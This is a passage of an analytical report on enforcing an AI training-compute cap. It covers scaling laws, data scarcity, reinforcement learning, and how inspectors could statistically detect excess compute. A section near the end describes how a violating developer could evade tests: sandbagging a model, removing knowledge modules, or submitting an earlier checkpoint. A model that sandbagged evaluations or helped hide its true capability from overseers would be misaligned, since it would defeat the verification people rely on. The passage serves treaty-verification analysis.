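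The slope within a model family is therefore a better guide to the effect of a hidden violation than the gap between R1 and o1. Training with ten times the capped compute would add about 9 points, rather than 2 or 3. Compliant developers would need about 15 months to catch up, rather than eight, if they could improve only through better recipes. They would catch up faster if the violator released its model and attributed its performance to a clever recipe, because they could then train on its output, as rivals do with American models now.

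Models from before the agreement complicate this, because MIRI's proposal would leave them in use and anyone could distill from them. Distillation would take little compute. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI would allow for post-training. As long as these older models are better than anything new, the violator and its rivals would distill from the same source, which should reduce the difference between them.

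However, the difference remains even when models share a teacher. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA, the one with 14 billion scored 59%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 34%. And once a violator's model surpasses the older ones, compliant developers no longer have a teacher as good as the model they are trying to match.

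## What extra compute buys when data run short or go to reinforcement learning

The estimates so far assume that a violator can always find new text to train on and spends its extra compute on predicting that text. But public text is finite, and developers now put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Both facts change how much capability a violator gains by exceeding the cap.

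### What a repeated token is worth

A developer that runs out of text can train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) compared this with training on new text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes over the data. In one set of runs, they held compute and model size fixed and varied only how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks did not drop noticeably until the number of passes exceeded about four.

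Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and 15 is a fitted constant. Four passes over the same text are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

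A 0.5% increase in loss is small, but it can outweigh the gain from a small violation. Hoffmann's formula gives a total loss of about 2.14 for a run of that size (9.3 × 10^21 FLOP), so 0.5% is 0.011, about a quarter of the reduction from doubling the compute. Training with 14% less compute would raise the loss by the same amount. A violator at 1.1 times the cap that had to make four passes over its text would thus end up with a slightly higher loss than a rival at the cap with enough fresh text.

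Later work finds that heavy repetition is worse than the 2023 formula implies. In that formula an extra pass can be useless but never harmful, although Muennighoff's team saw loss rise partway through runs of 44 passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as fresh but add a penalty for overfitting, which is what happens when a model memorises its training text and predicts new text less well. In its simplest form the penalty is

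P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Large models therefore suffer more from repetition than small ones. The team tested this by training the models that each formula recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new one recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model's loss was 0.09 lower. Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also gives overfitting its own term.

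Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about

2.7 × (training tokens per parameter)^0.24 passes

which is 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula doesn't reach that point until about 25 passes. When Chai and Xiong held the text fixed and divided compute in the best way between model size and passes, their fitted curves stopped improving at five or six passes. The models behind those curves had at most 361 million parameters, so the exact number may not hold at the scale of a treaty cap. But the papers agree that a second pass costs little.

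### Methods that stretch the same text

Some of the damage comes from training settings that developers chose for plentiful text. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, to ten times its usual value, which cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best model one could train on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. Adding passes or parameters eventually raised the loss under the usual settings, but with weight decay up to 30 times the usual value, the loss kept falling as the models grew.

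Training several models and averaging their predictions helped even more. Kim's team estimated that, with unlimited compute, the two methods together would match the usual approach trained on 5.17 times as much text. The best combination the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched the usual approach on 3.75 times as much text. In a separate test, the team trained eight copies of a Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

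Changing what the model predicts is another option. Diffusion language models fill in randomly masked words instead of predicting the next one, so each pass over a text is a new exercise. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million tokens. For diffusion models, repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes. These models learn slowly at first, however, and overtake standard ones only when compute is very large relative to the text:

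log10(U) = 0.460 × log10(compute) − 1.050

For 100 trillion unique tokens, the crossover would be at about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, a million times the compute of the largest known training run. This is a very large extrapolation from 100 million tokens, but it suggests that diffusion won't help anyone who trains on the whole public web.

But for a narrow subject with 10 billion tokens of data, the formula puts the crossover near 10^24 FLOP, and it may come much sooner. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model and a standard model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code. The diffusion model overtook the standard one within about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^12).

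Researchers disagree about why diffusion has an advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to the random removal of tokens, and reports that standard models do as well with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training) and weight decay. Prabhudesai's team tried random token removal and a form of dropout on standard models without success, but nearly closed the gap by training them on 16 different word orders. If a standard model can get the same benefit, a violator with scarce data and spare compute wouldn't need to switch to diffusion.

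Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. There is plenty of it. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that OpenAI's models produce 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year at 0.8 words per token. Its quality as training data is less certain. Villalobos and colleagues found the approach promising where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Elsewhere the evidence was mixed, because models trained repeatedly on model output can lose variety. Kim's team avoided this by mixing real and generated text. In their small but encouraging experiment, a new model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million real tokens plus text from an older model of the same size, beat the older model.

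### The cap at which text runs short

Under Hoffmann's constants, the best number of training tokens at a cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 4 trillion. That number grows as compute^(a/(a+b)), or compute^0.548, so a violator with ten times the compute needs 3.5 times as many tokens. The common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which the newer constants support, gives less than half as many tokens at the cap.

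| Cap (FLOP) | Tokens needed at 10 times the cap, Hoffmann's constants | Tokens needed at 10 times the cap, 20 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 14 trillion | 6 trillion |
| 10^25 | 50 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10^26 | 180 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10^27 | 630 trillion | 180 trillion |
| 10^28 | 2,200 trillion | 580 trillion |

In the 2024 version of their paper, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the part of the web indexed by search engines holds about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judge that a developer can use 10 to 40% of it without hurting performance, or 51 to 204 trillion tokens at the central estimate. Allowing for training on the same text more than once, they put the effective stock at about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the same research, gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval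 of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

If there are 100 trillion usable tokens, a training run must repeat data above 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP by Hoffmann's constants, or above 3 × 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Allowing four passes over the data raises these limits to about 4 × 10^27 and 5 × 10^28 FLOP. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far below all of these limits, and even a run that violated it by a factor of 100 would have enough fresh text.

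A violator can still gain from extra compute after text runs out, because it can enlarge its model. At the best split of compute between model size and data, limited model size accounts for 45% of reducible loss and limited data for 55%. Doubling the parameters cuts the model-size share of the loss by 21% (1 − 2^(−0.34)), which lowers reducible loss by 9.5%. With unlimited text, the same compute would lower it by 10.1%. The shortfall is larger when the cap is further above the point where text runs out. The table gives the fall in reducible loss if the violator puts all its extra compute into a larger model and never repeats text.

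| Position of the cap | 2 times the cap | 10 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Text is unlimited | 10% | 30% |
| Text runs out exactly at the cap | 9.5% | 25% |
| Cap is 10 times past that point | 6% | 15% |
| Cap is 100 times past that point | 3% | 8% |

By Hoffmann's constants, a cap of 10^27 FLOP is about three times the compute at which text runs out. Without repeating text, a violator that trained with twice the cap would lower reducible loss by about 8%, and one that used ten times the cap would lower it by about 20%, so either would keep at least two thirds of the usual gain. A violator would do better by repeating some text, because at 20 tokens per parameter even ten times the cap would require fewer than two passes, and it would lose almost nothing. Scarcity therefore starts to reduce the value of a violation at a cap of around 10^27 FLOP, and the reduction becomes large only above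 10^28.

These figures assume that a very large model trained on limited text doesn't overfit, which requires the stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues used. Epoch AI similarly calculated that, with a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens, larger models could add the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute before the gains levelled off. This effect probably explains part of the flattening in the Llama 3.1 family.

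A violator would run short of data much sooner if it kept its model small to reduce running costs, or if it wanted expertise in a narrow field. In the earlier example of 20 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens at MIRI's cap, using ten times the compute without enlarging the model would take 83 trillion tokens, most of the usable web. For some programming languages, Ni and colleagues consider 10 billion tokens a realistic supply of good text, which is 0.25% of the compute-optimal amount at the cap, calculated with Hoffmann's constants. Extra compute can still help in such fields, through repetition, generated text or reinforcement learning.

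### How far reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to grade the answers, but little new text. Early gains were large. According to an article Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind's policy writers, reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, an experimental DeepSeek model, on the AIME mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science test GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, its probable base model. Epoch AI thinks the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

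Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that such gains soon require very large increases in compute. He relies mainly on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. In that chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times as long when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate shown for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much of it. A later chart for o3 shows a similar rate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

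A score of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds of a correct answer rise 16-fold over four tenfold increases in compute, or double with each one. Doubling reinforcement learning compute multiplies the odds by 1.23 (2^0.301), which takes a model from 50% to 55%.

Ord concludes that reinforcement learning scales far worse than pretraining. He estimates that matching the jump between two GPT generations, which took about 100 times as much pretraining, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He gets that estimate by multiplying two rough conversions, from pretraining to thinking time and from thinking time to reinforcement learning. The 10,000-fold figure by itself is weaker evidence for his conclusion. With the slope that Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro, moving from 20% to 80% takes about 3,300 times as much training compute (10^(2.77/0.789)).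 The two tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the slopes are of the same order of magnitude.

R1-Zero's rapid improvement is also consistent with Ord's curve. DeepSeek trained it for 8,000 steps, nearly four tenfold increases from the first step, and the odds rose about as much per tenfold increase as they did for o3. The early steps look efficient because they used so little compute. The data are a bigger weakness in Ord's case. The charts come from OpenAI and cover one kind of test, and the company removed the compute figures from the o1 chart. Ord acknowledges that other companies' curves are hard to check. He also thinks the straight lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve, so gains should shrink further as scores approach the top.

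Much of the benefit of extra reinforcement learning comes from teaching the model to make use of longer thinking, so a rival can catch up without more training by letting its own model think longer. Ord estimates that the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 improved performance about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens per answer. If so, when a violator doubles its reinforcement learning, a compliant developer could match it by letting its own model think about 40% longer (3^0.301 = 1.39). The violator's model would still be cheaper to run for the same quality of answer, which matters most to a developer with many users. The compliant developer also can't catch up this way on problems where longer thinking no longer helps.

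### Why a single FLOP total is a weak guide

The usual method adds pretraining and post-training FLOP into one total. This worked while pretraining made up 90 to 99% of the total. Epoch AI reports that reasoning-training compute has since grown about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. How much a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total now depends on its starting level. In Ord's example, going from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises the total by only 9% (1.10 / 1.01). Once the two are equal, as an xAI chart suggests they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold.

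The same amount of hidden compute can therefore add very different amounts of capability. The next table starts from a model at the cap that scores 50%, and uses Ord's slope for reinforcement learning. For example, if reinforcement learning uses 10% of the cap, a hidden addition equal to 10% of the cap doubles the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The last row is for a different test and uses the slope from Mertens and colleagues.

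| Use of the hidden compute | Adding 10% of the cap | Adding 100% | Adding 900% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, starting at 1% of the cap | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning, starting at 10% | 55% | 67% | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning, starting at 50% | 51% | 58% | 71% |
| Pretraining | 51% | 56% | 69% |

Exceeding the cap by 10% can add from about 1 to 17 points on a test that suits reinforcement learning. These figures are rough, and the gains would be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to grade. The situation in the top row also shouldn't last under a cap on total compute. If reinforcement learning were that productive, compliant developers would move compute into it from pretraining until neither use was clearly better. A violator's extra 10% would then add about as much capability in either use.

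MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop compliant developers from making this shift with a model pretrained up to the main cap. The limit would hold down everyone's capability, but it would also make a violation more valuable. A violator who secretly spent another 10^23 FLOP on reinforcement learning would double the amount used there and gain about 5 points, while the same compute spent on pretraining would add less than one point. An inspector who knew only that the total was 10% over the cap couldn't tell which way the extra compute had been used.

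The training total may leave out some useful compute. Epoch AI gives the example of reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and take substantial compute to train and run. Compute used to generate synthetic data may also be left out. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that this was equal to about a quarter of the pretraining compute. The EU AI Act counts this kind of work, but Biden's executive order did not.

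Even under a low cap, a developer could generate a substantial share of its training text with a small fraction of the allowed compute. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, DeepSeek-R1 would need about 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP to write a trillion tokens (2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 10^12). That is 7% of the cap, for a quarter of the 4 trillion tokens that Hoffmann's constants imply. Whether generating this text counts as a violation would depend on how the treaty defines training compute.

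## The smallest compute ratio that tests can detect

Inspectors who doubt a developer's compute records could test whether the finished model is better than the declared compute allows. The smallest excess they could detect depends mostly on what they know about the training recipe. If they have a reference model trained at the cap with the same recipe, any difference in scores comes from compute or from chance. If they don't know the recipe, a high score could equally come from better methods.

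### A known recipe

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its designers could have asked, so a score depends partly on luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of the score as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly. On the science test GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points for a model that scores 50%. If two such models answer separate sets of 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 5.0 points.

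Inspectors must also choose how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, they see a difference between two equally good models in one comparison out of 20. At 80% power, they find a real difference of the stated size four times out of five. Together these require a true difference of 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or 14.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Denain's plot across developers gave about 12 points for ten times the compute, so the smallest detectable ratio is

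r = 10^(14.1/12) ≈ 15

MMLU-Pro has some 12,000 questions, which shrinks the smallest detectable difference to 1.8 points. For a model at 50%, that equals 0.072 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues found a gain of 0.789 for ten times the compute, so

r = 10^(0.072/0.789) ≈ 1.24

Nobody has published these two ratios. They are calculated from the slopes, so they change if the slopes do. The GPQA slope includes the effect of better recipes as well as compute. If that inflates the slope by 30%, as pooling all models did for the capability index, the smallest detectable ratio on GPQA Diamond rises from 15 to about 34. Using the slope of 0.467 for the large developers' bigger models raises the ratio on MMLU-Pro to 1.43.

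One false alarm in 20 is a lot for an accusation of breaking a treaty. At 0.1% significance (one false alarm in 1,000) and 95% power, the required difference is 4.9 standard errors, and the smallest detectable compute ratio becomes 1.45 on MMLU-Pro and well over 100 on GPQA Diamond.

### Getting more out of the same questions

Inspectors can reduce the error without writing new questions. Two models usually find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question removes much of the luck in which questions the test contains. Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers. Miller's formula covers both:

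smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √((V + 2S/K) / n)

V measures how much the true gap between the two models varies from question to question, S is the variance of a model's repeated answers to the same question, and K is the number of answers per question.

For a test with 198 questions, Miller's example gives a smallest detectable difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. The example uses V = 1/9, but its assumptions (success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a correlation of 0.5 between the models) give V = 1/12, which lowers the two figures to 12.9 and 6.8 points. The table converts the corrected figures into compute ratios, using the same slopes as before. The middle row assumes that inspectors combine ten tests as long and as sensitive as GPQA Diamond.

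| Test | Different questions, one answer each | Same questions, one answer each | Same questions, ten answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (198 questions) | 15 | 12 | 3.7 |
| Ten similar tests (1,980 questions) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (12,000 questions) | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 |

Two models trained with the same recipe probably agree more closely on which questions are hard than Miller assumes. With a correlation of 0.9, ten answers per question would lower the smallest compute ratio that GPQA can detect to about 2.3.

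Each additional answer per question reduces the variance by less than the one before. For a single model's score under these assumptions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number cuts it by more than two thirds. If a test needs no written reasoning, inspectors can reach that limit directly by using the probability the model gives to the right answer. Miller warns against removing the randomness by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which makes it always give its most likely answer. In one of his examples, this triples the remaining variance from 1/12 to 1/4, because the model is now always right on questions it used to get right 60% of the time and always wrong on those it used to get right 40% of the time.

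The calculations also assume that questions are independent. Some tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage can get them all wrong. For the reading test DROP, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. If MMLU-Pro's questions were as closely related, the smallest ratio it could detect would rise from 1.24 to 1.9.

A test also loses sensitivity when it becomes too easy. With different questions and one answer each, the smallest detectable compute ratio is 1.4 when both models score about 90% on MMLU-Pro, and 2.1 when both score 98%. Errors in the answer key would reduce sensitivity further, since they limit the score of even a perfect model.

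An index that pools many benchmarks still includes some questions that models find hard. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1 is 2.8 ECI points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.85 points. Two models measured that precisely would have to differ by 3.4 points for the index to distinguish them. If r times the compute adds 4.0 × ln(r) points, that gap takes 2.3 times the compute. If both models instead had five-point intervals, like o1-mini's, it would take 4.5 times. These ratios are probably too high for models that share a recipe, because part of the index's error comes from differences in what models are good at, and two models from one recipe tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

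### Differences between identical training runs

Adding more test questions cannot remove the random variation between training runs. Two runs with the same recipe and compute produce slightly different models because they start from different random values or train on the data in a different order. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this variation by training 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying only the starting values in ten and only the data order in the other ten.

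On benchmarks where identical runs disagreed, a single run's score also varied between its last checkpoints (saved versions of the model). Inspectors could therefore estimate the noise from one developer's saved checkpoints, without paying for a second training run. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the last 30 checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters differed by up to 1.7 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

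With the same amount of training noise on MMLU-Pro, the smallest detectable ratio would rise from 1.24 to 1.33, and it would stay near 1.2 even with unlimited questions. The noise estimate comes from a small model on a shorter test, where a few changed answers move the score more, so the real minimum may be lower. Reaching the 1.11 in the table would still require training noise well below this level.

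Heineman and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the noise. They judged each partly by how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better large model.

- Averaging the scores of a model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 tests.
- Dropping noisy subjects helped as well. A selection of 16 of MMLU's subjects separated models better than the full test did, and half of the 20 subjects with the most faulty questions were among the 20 noisiest.
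- Replacing right-or-wrong marking with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer helped most. It raised the average ratio of signal to noise from 10.0 to 31.5, and on one set of mathematics problems from 1.9 to 88.6.

The signal is the spread of scores among models trained on different data with similar compute, so tripling the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't translate directly into detecting a smaller excess of compute. The tripling does show how much information marking answers only right or wrong discards.

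### Loss on held-out text

Taken further, scoring by probability leads back to loss, which inspectors can measure on any text that was not in the training data. Every token then serves as a question. By Hoffmann's constants, a model trained with 1.1 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP has a loss 0.0032 lower than one trained at the cap. Suppose that the difference between the two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.5. Finding the gap then takes

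(2.8 × 0.5 / 0.0032)^2 ≈ 190,000 tokens

If related tokens triple the standard error, as related questions did on DROP, the test needs nine times as many tokens, or 1.7 million. That is still a small amount of text, so run-to-run noise limits what the test can detect. For instance, if the losses of identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.001, the smallest detectable compute ratio would be about 1.12.

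A gap in loss means little until inspectors convert it into compute, because the same gap represents a larger compute ratio for large models than for small ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a way to do this. They record a baseline model's loss on held-out text about 100 times during training and fit the curve

loss = A × (training steps + s)^(−α)

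where A, s and α are fitted constants. Reading the curve backwards gives the number of steps at which the baseline would have reached another model's loss. Dividing this by the figure for the baseline's own final loss gives a compute ratio, so a result of 1.1 means that the other model does as well as the baseline would with 10% more training. The team trained most of its smaller models three times, to see how much the ratio varied between runs.

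Their curve has no floor on loss, so it gives a compute estimate for any loss but understates large violations. Even if its slope were exactly right at the cap, a model trained with twice the capped compute would appear to have used 1.9 times the cap, and one trained with ten times would appear to have used about seven. The curve also follows a single run over time, the method that led Kaplan's team to underestimate the effectiveness of short training runs. A curve fitted to several finished runs of different sizes would be safer for a treaty.

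The method detects even minor changes in the training recipe. In one comparison of 200-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues changed only how training combined small batches of text before each update. The altered baseline appeared to have been trained with 5% less compute when tested on general text and 24% less when tested on specialised text. This result comes from a single run of each kind, but it suggests that inspectors looking for a 10% excess would have to match the reference model's recipe down to settings like this one. They would also need the model as it was before post-training, because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text.

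### An unknown recipe

Developers rarely share their full recipes, and then the differences between recipes matter far more than sampling error. The 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles of one developer's models covers 2.56 standard deviations of a bell curve, so the standard deviation in powers of ten is

log10(41) / 2.56 = 1.61 / 2.56 ≈ 0.63

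A typical model therefore performs as if it had been trained with about four times as much compute as it really was, or about a quarter as much. The sampling error of an MMLU-Pro score is equivalent to a compute difference of only 0.02 powers of ten, or about 5%, so a longer test would hardly help to detect smaller ratios.

Suppose that inspectors know how well this developer's models usually score for their compute, and look only for models that score too high. If they accept a 5% rate of false alarms, they have to ignore any model that looks as if it used less than 11 times the cap. To be caught with 80% probability, a violator must exceed the cap by

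r = 10^(2.49 × 0.63) ≈ 37

where 2.49 is the one-sided counterpart of the earlier 2.8 (1.645 + 0.84). A violator at twice the cap would set off the alarm 12% of the time, hardly more often than the 5% for honest developers, and one at ten times the cap would do so about half the time.

The figure of 37 is arithmetic based on one regression, and it moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change in the assumptions | Smallest detectable ratio |
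|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Two-sided test, as in the calculations for a known recipe | 58 |
| Part of the spread comes from errors in the compute estimates | 24 |
| The developer's usual efficiency is unknown | 87 |
| The test is MATH Level 5 | 160 |
| The slope is at either end of its 95% interval | 11 to 1,000 |

The third row assumes that 90% of compute estimates are within a factor of three of the true value, which is the uncertainty Epoch AI gives for its better estimates. Most of the open models have published sizes and token counts, so their errors should be smaller and the true ratio closer to 37. The fourth row adds the differences in average efficiency among the ten large developers, though part of those differences is estimation error. The last row keeps the scatter in test scores the same and changes only how much compute it takes to change a score by a given amount.

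The bell-curve assumption matters less, because in any symmetric distribution with this spread, one honest model in ten performs as if it had at least 6.4 (√41) times its actual compute. The 41-fold gap describes only the ten large developers' models, not the hundreds of fine-tuned versions from small developers. The lack of reasoning models in the data is a bigger concern, because reasoning training gives developers another way to differ and could widen the gap. But a treaty that restricted algorithmic research might narrow it.

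Averaging over several models from one developer should cancel out the effects of unusual recipes, but it reveals undeclared compute only if the developer starts cheating after inspectors have established its normal efficiency. If the developer has always used ten times its declared compute, the whole excess appears in the regression as a better recipe. Microsoft has an estimated 61-fold efficiency advantage over small developers, and inspectors could not distinguish such an advantage from undeclared compute using test scores alone.

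### Looking for a change in the pace of progress

Inspectors could also watch the whole field for a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested this by simulating a series of models whose capability rose at a steady pace until a chosen date and at twice that pace afterward. They gave each model noisy scores on a quarter of the available benchmarks, estimated capability from those scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. They raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was at least a set multiple of the slope before it.

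With moderate noise, this revealed a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold or eightfold acceleration took almost as long to detect as a doubling.

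Three months at double the usual pace of 0.55 index units a year add an extra 0.14 units. At the average slope k, that equals the gain from 2.3 times the compute, and two months equal the gain from 1.7 times. The method thus responds to fairly small gains, but it also produces many false alarms. In simulations where the pace didn't change, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and 14 to 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration were under way in one period out of ten, only 23% of the method's alarms would be correct even if it never missed one (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38)). Ho's team recommends it as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

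The method is also designed to detect a change in the pace of progress, which is what the simulations model, whereas a single violation raises the capability of one developer's models once without changing the pace. On real data, the method estimated that progress sped up in April 2024 to 1.95 times its earlier pace, just below the alarm level of two. The speed-up came several months before the first reasoning models, and the fit doesn't show what caused it. An alarm likewise wouldn't show whether the cause was a new kind of training recipe or more compute.

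### The uncertainty in time horizons

METR's time horizons are less precise than the capability index. METR puts the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, between 8.5 and 55 hours with 95% confidence. By Ho's formula, a model's time horizon grows as r^0.62, so the compute ratio between the two ends of that interval is

(55 / 8.5)^(1/0.62) ≈ 20

With the flatter exponent of 0.454 that Whitfill and colleagues found, the interval spans a compute ratio of about 60. If two models had intervals of this width and independent errors, the smallest detectable ratio between them would also be about 20 with the steeper exponent, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

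A researcher who co-wrote METR's time-horizon paper explained the uncertainty in its estimates in a note of January 2026. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing random selections from its tasks and redoing the estimate each time. The original paper had only about 170 tasks, because good ones are expensive to build, and few took people longer than two hours. The intervals used to run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, which corresponds to a ninefold range of compute. They widened as models began to solve most of the tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which corresponds to a 50-fold range of compute.

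Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than this, because both attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, the author sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Doubling the compute should lengthen the time horizon by 37 to 54%, not far above that range. When several people had completed a task, METR combined their times with the geometric mean. The ordinary average would have made the times about 25% longer. That difference wouldn't affect comparisons between models measured the same way, but it could mislead inspectors who compared METR's figure with one from another laboratory.

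### Hidden and underperforming models

All of these calculations assume that inspectors have the violator's best model and that their tests measure its full ability. A violator could train the model to answer some questions wrongly, which is called sandbagging. Inspectors with access to the weights could respond by briefly training the model on the tested tasks, which often restores a suppressed ability. Roland and colleagues did this with about half a million tokens per subject, and it quickly restored abilities that a developer had trained out of a finished model.

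Roland and colleagues' own technique holds up better. During training, it confines what a model learns about a subject such as virology to a separate module, which the developer can later remove. After removal, the model was about as hard to retrain on the subject as one that had never seen it. They developed the technique to keep dangerous knowledge from untrusted users, but a violator could use it to submit a weakened model. Inspectors who knew the training recipe could still detect this from the model's loss on general text, because removing the modules barely affects general performance.

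No test helps if the developer submits a different model. The developer could submit an earlier checkpoint, saved when training had used exactly the permitted compute, and keep the finished model for itself. The checkpoint would pass every comparison described here, and inspectors wouldn't test the finished model if they didn't suspect it existed.

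## When a small capability gap matters strategically

Tests can miss a violator that trained with twice the cap, and sometimes one that trained with ten times the cap. How dangerous that is depends on what the violator could do with the better model. The violator might reach a useful level of capability some months before its rivals. It might be able to do something that was impossible before. Or its model might beat a rival's in direct competition, for instance when one attacks a computer network that the other defends.

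### A lead, a threshold or a contest

A lead in months matters if the violator can use it before rivals catch up. Training with twice the compute gives a lead of two and a half months at the recent pace of frontier progress, or nearly five if rivals can improve only through better training recipes. That could be long enough to find flaws in a rival's software and exploit them before anyone fixes them. A hundred times the compute gives a lead of more than a year, but even that would be harmless if the violator needed several years to put the model to use. This assumes that the lead doesn't grow through automated AI research.

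A threshold is a level of capability below which some action fails and above which it works. A twofold gap matters if the rival's best model is just below the threshold and the violator's is just above it, but a hundredfold gap is harmless if both models are on the same side. Under MIRI's proposal, it is quite possible that everyone would already have a model above the threshold, because older models would stay in use and even a hundred times the cap is less compute than xAI used for Grok 3.

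The outcome of a direct contest depends only on the difference in capability between the two sides, and a small difference can be decisive. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt, gives an example from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about 2,400 to 4,000 Elo points, or from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. Under the Elo system, a player with a lead of d points has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). At that run's rate of improvement, doubling the compute added about 1,100 points, enough to win more than 99% of games, and even 10% more compute would be enough to win 71%.

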